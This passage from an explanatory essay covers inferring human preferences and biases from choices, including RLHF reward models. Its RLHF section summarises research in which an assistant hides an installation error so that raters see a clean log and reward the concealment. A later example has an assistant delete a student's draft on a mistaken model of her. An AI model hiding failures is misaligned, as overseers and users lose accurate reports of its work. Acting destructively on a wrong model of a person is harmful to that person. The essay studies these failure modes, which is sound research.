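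If every test gave a certain answer, a doctor with a c of 0.1 and one with a c of 0.9 would treat exactly the same patients. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c in that case. Similarly, an observer without sensory noise would report every distance correctly whatever her loss function. When there is doubt, the number of decisions needed to find c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, is

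ln(2/δ) / (density of cases near the threshold × ε)

If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near c are a tenth as common, it takes about 740.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the researcher and the doctor both know how probable a heart attack is for each patient. Lu's method makes a similar assumption, that people's beliefs match the true frequencies. Suppose a doctor starts treating patients when the true probability of a heart attack reaches 25%. Under these assumptions, we would infer that she considers a missed heart attack three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. But if she thinks the odds of a heart attack are half their true value, she must consider it six times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell suggest comparing a doctor's thresholds for different groups, such as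 insured and uninsured patients, to test whether she is fair. Different thresholds could also mean that she has different beliefs about the groups.

The method can still recover c when a doctor ignores some of the data. Suppose a doctor with a c of 0.3 looks only at a patient's blood pressure and heart rate, which suggest a 20% probability, and sends him home. His heart trace would have raised the probability to 60%, so a researcher who assumed that she had read it would conclude that c is above 0.6. If the researcher knows which data she uses, they can calculate the probability from those data alone and recover c as easily as before. If they don't know, they need a further technical condition and many more decisions, because halving the error takes about four times as many instead of twice as many. Knowing only that a doctor's decisions are nearly optimal is not enough to recover c, even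 with unlimited data.

A bias can make choices more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so a researcher can't tell from her path which one is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a researcher who knows about the optimism learns more from that person's path.

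### Measuring the bias where the goal is known

The researcher could learn how someone errs by watching them do tasks where the researcher already knows what they want. For instance, the man in the canteen could choose between two tokens that he can exchange for money. If he takes the nearer token unless the farther one pays at least 40 cents more, his pull towards near things is worth 40 cents. Now suppose he will pay up to 20 cents extra for the cake when it is at the front. Fruit must then be worth 20 cents more to him than cake, because the 40-cent pull puts the cake only 20 cents ahead.

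This calculation assumes that he values the tokens only for the money. If he also dislikes reaching for them, the 40 cents reflects a preference and the researcher has mislabelled it. The calculation also assumes that he is drawn to nearby tokens as strongly as to nearby food.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested the approach on simulated people who moved around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to temptation or took detours to avoid it, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a version that chose with Boltzmann noise, making 12 types. A neural network learned to imitate their planning from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the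 rewards in 1,000 new cases. Each score below is the share of the highest possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

| Model of the simulated person | Average of all 12 types | Short-sighted, no noise | Perfect planner with Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 67% | 83% | 9% |
| Network trained to plan with Boltzmann noise | 80% | 77% | 91% |
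| Network trained on the person's own planning, with known rewards | 90% | 81% | 91% |
| Network that learns planning and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 86% | 83% | 91% |
| The same, without that starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 72% | 88% | 9% |

The network that started with no assumption about planning did very badly, as we would expect from the impossibility theorem. Starting it with the assumption of perfect planning made the task feasible, because a roughly sensible person cannot want the opposite of what they seem to want and always fail to get it.

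On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation. For simulated people without random noise, that inaccuracy reduced the score more than the wrong assumption did. Even for the short-sighted type, the exact calculation scored 88%, while the network that had learned that type's planning scored 81%. For a person who planned perfectly, the scores were 98% and 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than this loss. In most cases with Boltzmann noise, however, the learned planner did far better than the exact one. They acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, and that they tested no real people. The networks date from 2019 and better ones would plan more accurately, but a researcher would still need another way to find out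 which rewards are known.

### Adding the person's beliefs

Someone who walks to a closed restaurant may have wanted to eat there and not known that it was closed. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) therefore inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their method considers possible people who differ in what they like, what they believe, how noisily they choose and how they weigh the future, and finds which would probably have acted as the observed person did.

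Evans and colleagues modelled *hyperbolic discounting*, a bias that divides the value of a reward d days away by, for example, 1 + d. A person with this bias takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), so she will change her mind when the 30 days have passed. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A model without this bias has to treat her path as a random error. Their method can infer that she prefers the café and did not foresee the temptation.

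Evans and colleagues also applied the method to three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and once took a detour around the doughnut shop to reach the café. It assigned a probability of 59% to the person preferring the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations of single trips. Their three most common explanations were the three that the model rated highest, and both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. These results show that the method's inferences somewhat resemble those people make about each other. The travellers were fictional, so it is unknown whether the method or the people were right. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

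*Inverse rational control* applies a similar idea to continuous movement, as in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) and a 2020 paper by Kwon and colleagues with the same title. The 2019 paper treats a person's actions as the best response to the world she assumes she is in, which may differ from the real one, and tests the method on simulated players who catch fireflies in virtual reality. If a player steers towards a firefly 10 metres away and stops after 8, she may believe that she moves 25% faster than she does, or she may mind the effort of a longer trip. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) aims to separate uncertain perception from the costs of acting in such tasks, including those where the noise depends on the person's own movements. These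 methods allow people to be wrong about the world but assume that they act optimally given their beliefs. If someone is careless, the fit will attribute her carelessness to false beliefs or unusual costs.

### A false belief that looks like a preference

Developers of AI assistants infer values from choices on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the assistant then learns to produce answers that score highly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, developers often make the reward model by replacing the final layer of a language model with one that outputs a single score.

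The formula for Boltzmann rationality, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, is the standard link between scores and choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists would recognise it as an ordinary model of consumer choice. It also warns that pooling many raters does not produce a neutral "human preference". Suppose half the raters pick answer A over answer B 95% of the time, and the other half pick it 25% of the time. The gaps in value between A and B are then 2.94 for the first group and −1.10 for the second, which average 0.92. But A wins 60% of all comparisons, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.41. *Direct preference optimisation*, which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

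The formula also assumes that raters know what they are comparing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (*When Your AIs Deceive You*, 2024) study raters who see only part of what an AI did. A simplified version of one of their examples shows how a false belief leads to a preference. A user asks an assistant to install some software, and a rater reads the log.

| What happened | What the rater sees | What it is worth to her |
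|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | a clean log | 3 |
| It failed and the assistant showed the error | an error message | 0 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | a clean log | −1 |

She compares two answers in which the installation failed. Answer A shows the error and answer B hides it. When she sees B's clean log, she thinks there is a 75% chance that the installation worked, so to her B is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2, and A is worth 0. With a β of 1, she picks B 88% of the time. A reward model fitted to her choices scores hiding the error 2 points above showing it, although by her own values hiding it is worth 1 less. If she had known that the installation failed, she would have picked B only 27% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would make the reward estimate more precise without correcting it.

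Lang and colleagues prove that, when raters see the same thing every time the AI does the same thing, an assistant that scores best with raters but doesn't serve them best must do at least one of two things. It makes raters overestimate its work more than the best assistant would, or it sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated, for instance by producing long logs that nobody wants to read.

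Developers could try to correct for the rater's belief. If they know that she gives a clean log a 75% chance of being genuine, they can deduce that

0.75 × (value of a working installation) + 0.25 × (value of a hidden failure) = 2

The true values of 3 and −1 satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and 8, which would reward an assistant for hiding failures. The commuter's average of 2 for punctual and late buses was ambiguous in the same way. Lang and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, developers cannot rule out changes in values that average to zero under those beliefs. Sometimes no such change is possible, as in their example with the long logs. Otherwise, developers need other evidence. If they showed the rater some installations that she could check fully, they would learn that a working one is worth 3 to her, and could then solve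 the equation to get −1 for a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour. The correction produced the right behaviour in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because the ambiguity remained. The researchers knew the simulated raters' beliefs exactly, but developers would have to estimate the beliefs of real raters, which can differ from person to person.

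### The cost of a slightly wrong model

No model of a person is exactly right, so we need to know how much small errors matter. Shah and colleagues describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, allows a month, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An assistant whose model of her includes hyperbolic discounting but not poor time estimates might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that she can write it again. Shah and colleagues cite a 2017 blog post by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans for the warning that a wrong model of someone's biases can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

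Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small biases in behaviour, if chosen to do the most damage, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They found support for these results in control tasks with simulated and human data.

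Under the Boltzmann formula, a tiny bias in choices can cause a large error in the inferred values. If a person picks A over B 99.9% of the time, the inferred gap in value is 6.9 when β is 1. A bias that raises this rate to 99.99% changes fewer than one choice in a thousand, but it raises the inferred gap to 9.2. Near 50%, the same bias would change the gap by only 0.004. Choices between options of similar value are therefore safer evidence, and they are also more informative about a doctor's threshold.

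A wrong β only rescaled the woman's preferences for drinks, but a wrong discount factor can reverse a preference. Suppose we know that an alert day is worth 2 more to a man than a sluggish one, and he chooses fruit over cake 73% of the time. If we assume a discount factor of 0.9, we conclude that he enjoys cake more than fruit, by 0.8. If his actual discount factor is 0.4, he enjoys fruit more, by 0.2. Lang and colleagues cite *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for the general point that a wrong account of how people choose can produce wrong rewards.

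Lang and colleagues also prove that if developers who knew the raters' beliefs could determine the values from the comparisons, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only proportionally small errors in the values. The proportion varies by case. In the software example, suppose developers know that a working installation is worth 3. They assume that the rater sees a clean log as an 80% chance of a working installation, when she actually puts the chance at 75%. They will infer that a hidden failure is worth −2 instead of −1. If she puts the chance at 95%, assuming 96% causes the same mistake, because she considers hidden failures so unlikely that their value barely affects her choices.

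*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related error, in which an inexact model of how the world changes leads to wrong beliefs about its state, which then distort the reward learned from comparisons. The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people compare options according to the Boltzmann formula. An added error term allows for more complicated rewards, but a systematic bias in how people compare options would still be mistaken for a preference.
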